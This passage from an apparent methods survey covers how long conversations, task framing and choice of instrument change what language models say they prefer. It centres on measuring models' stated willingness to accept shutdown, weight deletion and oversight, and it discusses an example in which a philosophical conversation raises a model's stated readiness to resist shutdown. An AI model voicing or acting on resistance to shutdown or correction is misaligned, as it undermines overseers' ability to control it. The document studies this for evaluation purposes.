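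### Attractors in conversations between models

If a model's conversations tend to end in the same place from different starting points, that place is an attractor. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, looked for attractors in 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. In some debates, two copies of one model took opposite sides, and in others two different models did. The researchers turned each reply into a list of 384 numbers that reflects its content and style, and subtracted the average for the topic. They then compared the final replies of debates between copies, using this score for model A:

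$$S(A) = \frac{\min_B d^2(A,B)}{W(A)}$$

Here d²(A, B) is the average squared distance between A's final replies and those of another model B, and W(A) is the average squared distance of A's final replies from their own center. Ko and Geiping take a score above 1 as a sign that A has a region of its own, and every model had one, from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash. But the first quantity always includes the second, because

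$$d^2(A,B) = \lVert \mu_A - \mu_B \rVert^2 + W(A) + W(B)$$

where μ is the center of a model's final replies. The score would be 2 even if two models' replies were indistinguishable, and it can never fall below 1. It is therefore poor evidence of separate regions, at least for the lower-scoring models.

When copies of the same model debated each other, the average paths of different models moved apart even from the same opening statements. The researchers repeated selected debates with three random seeds, and each model's repeats ended in a similar region. If the drift were random, they would have ended in different regions. The models also moved apart when neither copy had a side to defend, so the debate roles weren't the cause. Three repeats are few, but they suggest that a model's weights strongly influence where a conversation between its copies ends up.

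When two different models debated each other, their final replies were on average 23.6% closer together than when each debated a copy of itself. Claude Haiku moved the least toward its partners and GPT-4.1 nano the most. Some of this apparent movement is probably regression to the mean, because a model that happened to end unusually far from its partner when debating its copy would tend to end closer in any rerun. Stylistic habits also spread between models. Claude Haiku often comments on the conversation itself, and other models did so more when they debated it.

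The models' stated opinions, measured by a questionnaire about the topic after every turn, followed less of a pattern. Copies of a model with no assigned sides settled at a level typical of that model and didn't become steadily more extreme. In debates between different models, Gemini, GPT and Qwen generally moved toward neutral from either side, while Grok kept a strong stance.

### Toward the other side's view

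Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, measured changes of opinion more directly. They asked a model a question, gave it a task, and then asked the question again with the task still in the context. In the debate and persuasion tasks, the model exchanged arguments with another model for up to ten rounds. In the reading task, it was given political texts of up to 80,000 words, and in the research task, it searched the web and wrote a report. The researchers also tested whether the model changed its choice of tools when that choice implied an opinion, such as plastic or reusable utensils. The table shows how often the second answer or choice differed from the first.

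| Model and activity | Stated answers changed | Tool choices changed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, debate | 54.7% | 40.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 24.9% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5, reading | 13.5% | 10.1% |
| Grok 4, reading | 27.2% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reading | 13.0% | 25.6% |
| GPT-5, research | 1.7% | 9.9% |
| Grok 4, research | 10.8% | 24.7% |

GPT-5's rates of change after debate (54.7%) and after research (1.7%) aren't directly comparable because the questions differed. The debates were about moral dilemmas and unsafe requests, including many on which models tend to disagree, while the reading and research tasks used 51 political survey questions. GPT-5 changed 13.5% of its answers to the political questions after reading, compared with 1.7% after research. Geng and colleagues think research had less effect than reading because the software collected short excerpts and summaries instead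 of whole documents.

Stated answers and tool choices often changed by different amounts, and neither was consistently more stable. After debates, GPT-5 changed more of its stated answers than its tool choices, and Claude Sonnet 4 did the reverse. In the persuasion task, stated answers changed mostly in the early rounds, while tool choices kept changing as the conversation went on. An evaluator who checks only stated answers could miss changes in tool choices.

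The main comparison has no control for retest noise. If a model gives one of two answers with probability p each time, two independent answers differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 18% when p is 0.9. There is also no control in which the models answer again after an irrelevant text of equal length. GPT-5's answers to the political questions changed by 1.7% after research, which puts a rough upper limit on their noise, so noise can't explain most of the 13.5% change after reading. There is no such limit for the moral dilemmas. The 9.9% change in GPT-5's tool choices after research could be largely noise.

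The direction of the changes is stronger evidence that the content of the text caused them. After reading, the models' stated answers moved toward the politics of the text, whether conservative or progressive. Noise or length would not push answers in opposite directions depending on what the models read.

Geng and colleagues then tested which part of the content matters. With Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3.1, they blanked out the 10 to 200 sentences closest in meaning to each survey question and measured the changes again. For Grok and three conservative texts, 90.0% of answers changed with the full text and 83.3% to 90.0% with sentences missing. These figures are much higher than 27.2% because they come from a smaller selection of texts and questions. For progressive texts, the share of changed answers rose in some versions and fell in others. With three texts and ten questions, each answer accounts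 for about 3 percentage points, so the small differences mean little.

Grok therefore could change its answer to a question even without the passages most relevant to it. The researchers conclude that the overall framing of a text matters more than specific information. That is plausible, but a long political book will still contain relevant arguments after losing 200 sentences. The opposite test also gave mixed results. When Grok received only the most relevant sentences from the conservative texts, it changed 76.7% to 90.0% of its answers, so for this model a small part of the text was nearly enough.

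### Context as evidence about a character

The overall slant of a text could matter because it indicates what kind of speaker comes next. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, turn this idea into a formula. They treat a model as if it were working out which character it should continue as, with the earlier text as evidence. Bayes' rule gives the odds of a particular character over the default:

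$$\text{odds after the text} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{p(\text{text} \mid \text{character})}{p(\text{text} \mid \text{default})}$$

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each reply that fits the character adds to the total. In practice, later replies add less than earlier ones. With N replies that all fit the character, the formula is

$$\log \text{odds} = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

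where b is the starting log-odds, γ is the strength of the evidence and α is how quickly its effect diminishes.

Take the model that says it would resist shutdown 0.1% of the time when asked alone and 2% of the time after the philosophical conversation. In log-odds, these are −6.9 and −3.9, so the conversation added 3.0 and multiplied the odds by about 20. If the model's 20 replies all count as evidence for a character that would resist, and α is 0.5, then γ is 0.67. Continuing the same kind of conversation would have this effect:

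| Replies that fit the character | Log-odds | Chance of "I would resist" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6.9 | 0.1% |
| 20 | −3.9 | 2% |
| 50 | −2.1 | 11% |
| 105 | 0.0 | 50% |
| 200 | 2.6 | 93% |

The evidence accumulates smoothly and at a slowing rate, but the behavior changes slowly at first and then quickly. An evaluator who stopped after 20 replies would see a small effect and might miss a large one later.

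To test the formula, Bigelow and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 earlier exchanges in which the assistant answered yes-or-no questions as a particular character would, such as a psychopath or a narcissist. They also pushed the model's activations toward or away from each character. In the formula, this adds a constant to the log-odds, so the model needs fewer or more examples before it answers as the character would. The formula's predictions correlated with the model's behavior at 0.98, including when the activations were pushed by amounts not used to fit the formula. It also predicted well how many examples the model needed to have a 50% chance of answering as the character would. Two other small models behaved similarly.

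These histories were unusually one-sided because every earlier answer fit the character. In a normal chat, many replies fit the default assistant and would count as evidence for it. This could explain why requests for practical explanations brought Qwen back to the default assistant. It could also help explain attractors, since each reply becomes evidence for the character that produced it.

If drift comes from attention decay, with long contexts simply weakening the system prompt or the default, meaningless filler should have about as much effect as real conversation. In ContextEcho it didn't, which favors an explanation based on content, such as accumulating evidence. But the gap appeared early and then stopped growing, which is harder to explain if evidence keeps accumulating. Perhaps the first stretch of real work provides nearly all the evidence about what kind of conversation it is.

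### When changing an answer is justified

A model should change its answer when a user points out a fact it has overlooked, but a before-and-after test would count that change as a shift. Some of GPT-5's changes in the debates that Geng and colleagues set up may have been reasonable responses to good arguments.

To test whether an argument changed a model's answer over a forty-turn conversation, an evaluator can present the argument in a single message in a new context and ask for the model's view. If the answer changes as much as it did in the conversation, the argument is probably responsible. If it changes much less, something else in the conversation had an effect, such as the user's persistence or the model's earlier agreement. A model that is weighing reasons should also change its answer less for a bad argument than for a good one, and hardly at all when a user repeats an argument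 for the tenth time, because repetition adds almost no evidence. If the argument comes from a political book, the model should take into account that the book presents one side.

The evidence account shows why a change can follow Bayes' rule and still be unjustified. Twenty replies that sound like an AI with a strong interest in its own survival are good evidence about how the next reply in that text would sound, but not about whether an AI should resist being shut down. A model that treats them as evidence about both will change its position on shutdown for no good reason, even if it predicts text well.

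Some behavior shouldn't change even in response to a good argument. Half of the questions in the debates were about unsafe requests, where a model can't check most of what its opponent claims, and a persuasive argument for complying may be what a malicious user would write. Refusing firmly denies help to some honest users, but if arguments could overcome the refusal, anyone could get around it. The case for consistency is even clearer when a user is suicidal, since nothing in 350 earlier messages could justify failing to discourage them.

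In the forty-turn conversation, the user argued that anything with projects has a reason to go on existing. The model could reasonably accept that without concluding that it should resist its developers, because other reasons can outweigh a reason to go on existing. If the model had said that it might have such a reason but would still accept the decision to shut it down, the argument would have changed its view of the premise but not its answer about shutdown.

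## How much of a measured value belongs to the model

The way an evaluator asks a question can change a model's answer, just as earlier conversation can. To measure how a model regards shutdown, one researcher might have it choose between shutdown and some other outcome. Another might let it collect points under a rising penalty and record where it stops. If the two procedures lead to different conclusions about the same model, a result from either one reflects both the model and the procedure.

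Generalizability theory estimates how much of the error in a measurement comes from each of several sources, such as the raters, the test items and the occasions of testing (*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, 2025). The psychologist Lee Cronbach and three colleagues set out the theory in a 1972 book. Older theories of reliability treat error as a single quantity.

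### Variance from models and from instruments

Suppose three instruments each score how willing three models are to accept shutdown, from 0 to 10. The figures are invented.

| | Instrument 1 | Instrument 2 | Instrument 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Model B | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Model C | 6 | 9 | 2 |

Instrument 2 scores every model three points higher than instrument 1 does, so both rank the models in the same order. Instrument 3 reverses that order. Averaging the scores from instruments 1 and 3 would make the three models look identical.

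The theory calls the thing a researcher wants to describe the object of measurement, which here is the model. A condition that varies between measurements, such as the instrument, is a facet. The score of model m on instrument i in repeat r is then a sum:

$$X_{mir} = \mu + M_m + I_i + (MI)_{mi} + e_{mir}$$

Here μ is the overall average, and M is how far the model's average across all instruments lies above or below μ. I is what the instrument adds to every model's score, like the three points from instrument 2. MI is what the instrument adds to one particular model's score, as when instrument 3 raises A and lowers C. The last term, e, is retest noise. Each term has a variance, called a variance component, which researchers estimate from a full table of scores.

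The generalizability coefficient is the share of the variance between the models' average scores that would reappear with a fresh set of instruments and repeats. With nᵢ instruments and nᵣ repeats on each, it is

$$G = \frac{\sigma^2_M}{\sigma^2_M + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{MI}}{n_i} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_e}{n_i n_r}}$$

If all three components equal 4, one answer from one instrument gives a coefficient of 0.33. Ten repeats on that instrument raise it to only 0.48, because repeats reduce noise but not the effects specific to the instrument. One answer from each of ten instruments takes the same number of requests and gives 0.83.

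The formula omits the variance of I because it doesn't affect comparisons between models tested with the same instruments. It does matter for a claim about a level, such as "this model accepts shutdown at least 99% of the time". For such claims, *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) gives a second, absolute coefficient. This coefficient also counts the effects that all subjects share as error, so it can never be higher than the first.

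Whether a component of a measured value counts as error depends on the claim the value is used to support. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) gives the example of a model that works unusually well with one scaffold, the software that organizes its calls and tools. A company choosing a complete system wants to include that advantage, while someone ranking models regardless of scaffold would treat it as error.

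The shares also depend on what the researchers chose to vary. In *Stable Personas*, the assigned persona accounted for about 90% of the variance in scores, differences between repeated conversations for about 7%, and the wording of the prompt for less than 1%. Strongly contrasting personas will make the other shares look small, so these figures are weak evidence of how much conversations matter when the persona stays the same.

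Averaging over instruments only makes sense if they measure the same thing. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) gives an example from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Differences between four prompt wordings explained only 2.7% of the variance in estimated accuracy. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses ran past the length limit. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to prompt wording to 70%.

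### The case for coherent preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, argue that large models have coherent value systems. They wrote 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid impact, and had 23 models choose between pairs of them. They then fitted a utility to each outcome, with an average μ and a variance σ², so that the chance of choosing x over y is

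$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. If x is one point better than y and both variances are 1, the model chooses x 76% of the time.

If a model chose haphazardly, no set of utilities would fit its choices. The larger the model, the better its fitted utilities predicted choices left out of the fitting. The largest models showed circular preferences (x over y, y over z, and z over x) in fewer than 1% of sampled triples. When asked open-ended questions, such as which one painting they would save from a fire, the largest models picked their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

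Mazeika and colleagues also found that the utilities stayed highly correlated across seven languages and when they added typing errors, rephrased the questions or changed the option labels. The utilities hardly changed when the questions came after long software engineering logs.

Even order effects may reflect a model's preferences. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it picked whichever was listed as option A. It always took $10,000 over the car, and always took the car over $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues infer that the model expresses indifference by always picking A when it has to choose. Averaging the two orders turns such answers into a 50–50 split, and utilities fitted this way predicted other choices better. That is good evidence for their interpretation, at least for choices between two options.

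Newer models give similar results. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. The paper also reports a gap between these utilities and the models' behavior, so a coherent ranking doesn't guarantee that a model acts on it.

The most widely discussed result was that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that such high-level findings did not replicate when indifference was an allowed answer. A preference that disappears when a neutral option is available is weak support for a claim about how the model values lives, although the ranking may reflect a faint leaning that a forced choice can reveal and a neutral option hides.

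### What the task changes

Paraphrases and old software logs give a model little reason to answer differently. The task the model is doing when it makes the choice might give it more reason, and *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested this. Five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, made more than 1.2 million choices in five contexts. In four, the model was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, and the fifth was a neutral prompt with only the question. One line before the question set the context, and another after it instructed the model to reason within that context before choosing A or B.

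In the first experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits, including "better vibes" and higher life expectancy. Trhlik and colleagues tested every pair of contexts for each model and trait, 300 comparisons in all. The choices differed significantly in 37% of them, when chance alone would produce about 5%. For Llama 3.3 70B, the choices also differed significantly in 37% of comparisons between contexts, compared with 10% between paraphrases and 5% between temperatures.

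All five models shifted toward countries in the Global South when they wrote a video script, and toward the Global North under the neutral prompt. Retest noise wouldn't shift all five in the same direction. The neutral prompt, which most earlier studies used, therefore gave results from one end of the range.

The second experiment used 50 outcomes and utilities like those of Mazeika and colleagues. The broad ordering was very stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts. Still, 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts, although the average change was only 2.5 places out of 50. Rankings of outcomes about human life, animals and the model's own survival were less stable than rankings of world events. For six of seven world regions, Claude ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death there under the school essay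 prompt, but it did so for no region under the news, Reddit or neutral prompts.

Exchange rates changed more. The rate between two outcomes is the ratio of their utilities, with "no change" set at zero. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. Noise alone would push this figure above 1, because it compares the extremes of five estimates. Ratios also become very large when one utility is close to zero, which probably explains why some pairs changed more than 30-fold. Rates typically differed less between any two contexts, by a factor of 1.55.

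The two sets of results are compatible. Suppose outcomes x and y have utilities of 1.0 and 1.2, each with a variance of 1, and a new context raises x to 1.4. The chance of choosing x rises from 44% to 56%, so the preference flips. A correlation across 50 outcomes would barely change, because it depends mostly on large gaps in utility, like the one between a nuclear war and a gift of money. High correlations are therefore good evidence for a broad ranking but not for any particular trade-off.

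A defender of stable model values could reply that a task changes what an answer means. A columnist may write one thing in an editorial and another in a diary without changing their values, and a model writing a Reddit post may be guessing what the user wants to post. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate a change in preference from a change in this guess. But models nearly always work within some task, and the choices they make there are the ones that have consequences. An evaluator concerned with those consequences has to test models within tasks, even if some deeper preference stays the same.

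The evidence therefore supports a broad, fairly stable ranking in large models, but it doesn't justify giving one exchange rate per model without the context that produced it.

### From task framing to conversation history

Trhlik and colleagues' experiments used two-line prompts that told the model what to write next, with no earlier turns. Unlike these task framings, a conversation history can run to hundreds of turns and may contain commitments that the model's later replies tend to follow.

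If two lines about a school essay can change a trade-off, that trade-off depends partly on the surrounding text, so an evaluator can't assume that it will stay the same through a long conversation. It is also reasonable to guess that close trade-offs will change before the broad ranking does. But an evaluator can't infer from the effect of those two lines how large the effect of a long conversation would be, which direction it would take, or whether it would grow with each turn.

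The software logs in Mazeika and colleagues' test look more like a long history, but their content was unrelated to the choices. In Geng and colleagues' study, models shifted their political answers toward the political text they had read. So if a model's choices stay the same after irrelevant text, that is weak evidence that they would stay the same after a relevant conversation.

### Fifteen outcomes through five instruments

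Other researchers have measured models' preferences and reached different conclusions from Mazeika and colleagues. But they also used different models, outcomes and instruments, so it is hard to know which difference matters. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, kept the models and outcomes the same and changed only the instrument. The 15 outcomes all concern the models themselves, such as shutdown, deletion of their weights, repetitive work and human oversight. Eight models faced each outcome five times through each of five instruments:

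- A forced choice between two outcomes, in the wording that Mazeika and colleagues used.
- A ramp, in which the model collects points at a cost that rises in numbered steps, until it stops.
- The same kind of ramp with the cost described in words.
- A direct question about the rate at which the model would trade one outcome for another.
- A question asking the model to predict which of two outcomes it would choose.

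The object of measurement here is a model's profile, meaning its scores on all 15 outcomes. Three models had too many missing scores, so the main analysis covers GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. It produced these variance components:

| Source of variance | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome (the ranking common to all models and instruments) | 0.1883 | 17.9% |
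| Model × outcome | 0.0279 | 2.7% |
| Instrument × outcome | 0.3124 | 29.7% |
| Model × instrument × outcome | 0.1963 | 18.6% |
| Repeats | 0.3279 | 31.1% |

The model × outcome component measures differences between models' profiles that appear on every instrument, while the three-way component measures differences that appear on only some. They sum to 0.2242, and the three-way component makes up 87.6% of that total. So when one model seems to dislike shutdown more than another, most of that difference would typically change with a new instrument.

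This share would be above zero even if the instruments agreed perfectly, because some are noisier than others. Hung therefore simulated 200 studies in which a single profile for each model determined its answers on all five instruments. The simulated share averaged 27.8%, with a 95th percentile of 36.5% and a maximum of 44.2%. The measured share is about twice that maximum, so the dependence is clearly real for these models and instruments. The measured share also stayed between 77.7% and 93.4% when Hung removed any one instrument, any one model, or four outcomes that suited the verbal ramp poorly.

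### From five instruments to 38

The coefficient for the design that Hung ran follows from the table:

$$G = \frac{0.0279}{0.0279 + \dfrac{0.1963}{5} + \dfrac{0.3279}{5 \times 5}} = \frac{0.0279}{0.0803} \approx 0.348$$

The ratio of signal to error, G/(1 − G), grows in proportion to the number of instruments, as long as each gets the same number of repeats. We can therefore use this ratio to calculate how many instruments would raise G to 0.80.

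1. With five instruments, the ratio is 0.348/0.652 = 0.534.
2. A coefficient of 0.80 requires a ratio of 0.80/0.20 = 4.
3. The ratio therefore has to grow by a factor of 4/0.534 = 7.49.
4. Five instruments times 7.49 is 37.5, so a study would need 38.

More repeats wouldn't help much. With one instrument and one repeat, the coefficient is 0.051. Unlimited repeats on that instrument would raise it to 0.124, and unlimited repeats on all five would give only 0.415.

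The 38 instruments would also have to be as varied as a random sample of all possible instruments. The existing five already overlap. Averaged over the models, the forced-choice and self-prediction profiles correlated at 0.99, and those of the two ramps at 0.86. The forced choice was almost uncorrelated with the numerical ramp (0.01) and negatively correlated with the verbal ramp (−0.29), though Hung notes that an error in the direction of the verbal ramp could explain the negative value. Adding thirty more versions of the forced choice would increase the number of instruments without testing whether the preference shows up in any other way.

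A deeper objection is that a forced choice may measure which outcome a model ranks higher, while a ramp measures what the model will give up to avoid an outcome. If so, some of the 87.6% reflects real differences between two kinds of preference, and a claim that a model "prefers" something would still have to specify which kind.

The coefficient of 0.348 also answers a narrower question than it seems to. It concerns what distinguishes one model from another and leaves out the ranking that all the models share. For the claim that a given model ranks engaging work above repetitive work, the shared ranking is part of the signal, and the instrument × outcome component becomes part of the error. The same table then gives

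$$\frac{0.1883 + 0.0279}{0.1883 + 0.0279 + \dfrac{0.3124 + 0.1963}{5} + \dfrac{0.3279}{25}} \approx 0.65$$

By this measure, 11 instruments would be enough to reach 0.80. Hung's warning therefore applies most strongly to claims that one model cares about something more than other models do, and less strongly to claims about what models in general rank high or low.

### What exclusion and standardization do

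The three excluded models were not a random selection. Hermes 3 often ran into the length limit. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 18.4% of the scored requests and gave exactly zero for every exchange rate, which left no profile to analyze on that instrument. Llama 3.1 70B often gave answers in the wrong format. The remaining five models had similar average profiles, with correlations between 0.62 and 0.95, but Claude's correlations with them were only 0.13 to 0.54. If Claude's preferences really do differ, leaving it out removed some of the variance between models that the study was designed to measure, and may have lowered the coefficient.

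Hung also standardized each model's 15 scores on each instrument to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, because a utility and a stopping point on a ramp have different units. The study therefore can't show whether one model is more accepting of everything than another, or cares more strongly. A model that barely distinguishes between the outcomes gets a profile as pronounced as any other. Gemini gave zero for 96% of its exchange rates and stayed in the analysis, so standardizing probably stretched its few other answers into a full profile. This could make noise look like disagreement, but it can't explain the main result, because the share stayed above 78% whichever model or instrument Hung removed.

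Five models are also too few to estimate the coefficient precisely. If the components are normally distributed, a standard calculation from Hung's figures gives a 95% interval of about 0.04 to 0.58. The central estimate of the number of instruments needed to reach 0.80 is 38, but the number could range from about 15 to more than 500.

Results for single outcomes are less certain still. Human oversight had the highest coefficient, 0.894, so the instruments largely agreed on which of the five models were more willing to accept it. Shutdown had a coefficient of 0.305. Four outcomes, including weight deletion and leaving a distressing conversation, had a coefficient of zero, but the models may still have preferences about them. If all five models disliked weight deletion equally, there would be no variance between models and the coefficient would be zero.

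### An interval from 0 to 0.879

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, first posted in March 2026, Gringras asked a similar question about safety scores. Six models answered questions from four benchmarks, on social bias, truthfulness, excessive refusal and sycophancy. The models answered both directly and through three scaffolds, producing 60,112 scored answers. One scaffold, map-reduce, divides a question into parts, sends them to separate copies of the model and combines the results.

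On average, the scaffold made little difference, accounting for 0.5% of the variance in the answers, compared with 15.1% for the benchmark. But its effect was large for some combinations of model and benchmark. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered the safety score of Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 percentage points and raised that of Llama 4 by 18.8. This is partly because map-reduce removed the answer options from most of the parts, so the copies were answering a different kind of question.

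Gringras then calculated how well a model's average safety score would generalize to other scaffolds and benchmarks. The coefficient was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. Gemini 3 Pro had no sycophancy results, so this analysis also uses five models. Leaving out the sycophancy benchmark raised the coefficient to 0.58, and restoring the excluded data lowered it to 0. A method that handles missing results gave 0.37 with all six models included.

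If the true value is at the bottom of this interval, a ranking by average safety score would depend entirely on the evaluator's choice of benchmarks and scaffolds, while at the top it would be reliable enough for many practical purposes. The data are consistent with both, so they don't show that overall safety scores are unreliable. They also can't establish that safety scores are less reliable than Hung's preference profiles, since 0.348 lies well inside the interval.

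Even this interval may be too narrow. Gringras calculated it by repeatedly drawing five models with replacement from the original five and recomputing the coefficient. Only about 4% of such draws contain all five models, so the procedure is rough. It also kept the same four benchmarks every time, although the claim is meant to cover others. More questions per benchmark wouldn't solve either problem. Gringras concludes that nobody should approve or block a model's release based on one combined score, which is sensible because that decision requires evidence that the score is reliable.

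### Adding conversation history

Hung asked the models every question in a single turn, so the conversation history was always empty. Holding the history constant doesn't remove its effect. If a model dislikes shutdown only when the question comes with no earlier conversation, that dislike appears in the model × outcome component and looks like a stable property of the model.

To separate the two, an evaluator could ask every question through every instrument after each of several histories. With nₕ histories, the coefficient for a model's profile becomes

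$$G = \frac{\sigma^2_{mo}}{\sigma^2_{mo} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{moi}}{n_i} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{moh}}{n_h} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{moih}}{n_i n_h} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_e}{n_i n_h n_r}}$$

The letters m, o, i and h stand for model, outcome, instrument and history. The new component σ²ₘₒₕ measures how much a model's profile changes between histories on every instrument. The component σ²ₘₒᵢₕ measures changes that appear only for certain combinations of history and instrument.

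Nobody knows how large these components are for Hung's models, but an invented split shows what they would do. Suppose that 0.010 of the 0.028 for model × outcome really comes from the history, which leaves 0.018. Suppose also that the three-way component of 0.196 consists of 0.150 from instruments alone and 0.046 from combinations with the history. With five instruments, the coefficients would be:

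| Histories | Repeats per history and instrument | Answers per outcome | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 25 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 1 | 25 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 1 | 50 | 0.32 |

An evaluator who used only one history would still calculate 0.35, because the formula without histories counts the 0.010 as signal, but the coefficient for other histories would be 0.22. Using the same 25 answers for five histories instead of five repeats would raise the latter to 0.28 and also show how much the history matters. Even with unlimited histories, the instruments would limit the coefficient to 0.375.

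In *Stick to your Role!*, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024) gave 21 models a 40-item questionnaire about values after short conversations about grammar, jokes, poems, history or chess, asking each item separately. Without an assigned role, the most stable model was Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, whose value profiles from different conversations correlated at 0.84 on average. The average for Llama 2 70B Chat was 0.47. These models are old and some of the disagreement may be retest noise, but the topics had nothing to do with values, and the models differed widely in how consistent their profiles were across conversations.

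The formula treats the histories as a random sample from a stated mix, such as the conversations people have with a particular product. Messing similarly distinguishes conditions that researchers sample from conditions they choose deliberately. If the question is how a fresh chat differs from forty turns of philosophy about survival, those conditions are deliberately chosen, and the evaluator should report the two rates separately.

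## Designs that separate the model from the conversation

The user who posted the forty-turn exchange about shutdown had one answer from one conversation. An evaluator can replay that conversation as often as the budget allows, changing one thing at a time, and each change can rule out one alternative explanation for the answer.

### Repeated runs

Chance is the easiest explanation to rule out. The evaluator sends the forty turns and the shutdown question 1,000 times, and the question alone another 1,000 times. If the model says it would resist in 20 of the long conversations and in 1 of the short ones, sampling noise does not plausibly explain the difference.

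*Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this control to study whether a model's confidence changes as it elaborates on an answer. In one condition, the model answered each question and then received four neutral requests to elaborate in the same conversation. In another, it answered the same question five times, each in a fresh context. The spread of those five answers estimates retest noise, and only variation beyond it counts as drift. This assumes that noise is the same in both settings, but a model's answers may vary more after a long history. Repeating the long conversation would measure that variation directly.

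In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) ran a much larger experiment on models used as judges. Twelve models decided whether code was ready for production, whether a comment was appropriate or whether a meal was healthy. They judged each of 63 items ten times alone and ten times after each of several histories of 5 to 50 earlier judgments. A model's most common answer changed in 15.3% of the comparisons. Some of those changes are noise, and a second batch of runs without a history would show how many. The average shift was 13.5 percentage points on items where a model's answers without a history were most divided, and 4.1 points where those answers all agreed. An evaluator who tests only clear-cut questions will therefore probably underestimate how much a conversation can change a model's answers.

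### Random order and balanced order

When several test questions share a conversation, their order could also explain changes in the answers. In a smaller experiment, Temkit had three models judge 21 items in a single conversation, with their own earlier answers as the history. The clearly good items came first, then the borderline ones, then the clearly bad ones. The share of "no" answers rose from 7% at the start to 100% by position 14, which Temkit interprets as earlier turns in the conversation biasing later answers.

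But the clearly bad items begin at about that position, so the share would have risen even if earlier answers had no effect on later ones. The sorted conversations showed no significant overall shift compared with the cold answers to the same items. When Temkit mixed good and bad items, the trend disappeared, as it would if the sorting had caused it.

A random order breaks the link between an item and its position, but only on average. With four items and four random orders, the chance that a given item never comes first is (3/4)⁴, or about 32%. A balanced order removes this element of luck. For four items it takes four conversations:

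| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Conversation 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Conversation 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Conversation 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

This arrangement is a balanced Latin square. Every column contains each item once, so each item occupies every position once. The rows contain these neighboring pairs:

- Conversation 1: 1→2, 2→3, 3→4
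- Conversation 2: 2→4, 4→1, 1→3
- Conversation 3: 3→1, 1→4, 4→2
- Conversation 4: 4→3, 3→2, 2→1

These are all twelve possible pairs, so each item comes directly after every other item exactly once. Each item's number in the square is the remainder when the conversation number times the position is divided by 5. In conversation 3, position 4, the product is 12, so the remainder is 2 and item 2 goes there. The same rule, with the prime in place of 5, works for any number of items that is one less than a prime, such as 6, 10 or 12. Other constructions cover the remaining even numbers.

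The first column is the cold condition, because each item opens one of the conversations.

The reduction grows quickly with the number of items. Ten items have more than 3.6 million possible orders, but a balanced square needs only ten. *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (2026) used such a square to vary the order in which it offered models ten approaches to psychotherapy, and ran each order three times for every case. An odd number of items generally needs twice as many conversations as items. In *StochasT*, which tests models on questions about a picture, Qing, Mao and Gong (2026) avoid this by adding an unscored request to describe the picture when the number of questions is odd. They also warn that the method suits only questions that don't depend on each other, which rules out questions like "Which one would you pick?" that can't come first.

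### What balancing can and can't correct

Suppose four items ask a model to rate, from 0 to 10, how strongly it objects to shutdown (item 1), deletion of its weights (2), repetitive work (3) and retraining (4). Carryover is additive if an earlier question adds the same amount to a later rating whatever the later question is. In this invented example, every earlier question in the conversation adds one point:

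| | Shutdown | Deletion | Repetitive work | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked cold | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Always asked in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| Average over the balanced square | 3.5 | 4.5 | 6.5 | 7.5 |

In the fixed order, the gap between shutdown and retraining grows from 4 points to 7. The balanced square restores it to 4 because each item appears in each position once, and so gains an average of (0 + 1 + 2 + 3)/4 = 1.5 points. The items are comparable again, but all their ratings are 1.5 points above the cold ones. An evaluator who reported 3.5 as the model's objection to shutdown would rank the items correctly but overstate the objection by 1.5 points. Temkit's mixed conversations had the same limitation, since the answers showed no trend over positions but still differed overall from the cold ones.

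No item follows itself, so the correction is slightly uneven if some questions add more to the next item's score than others do. If only the deletion question has an effect, and it adds 2 points to the next item, the other three items each gain half a point on average and the deletion question gains nothing.

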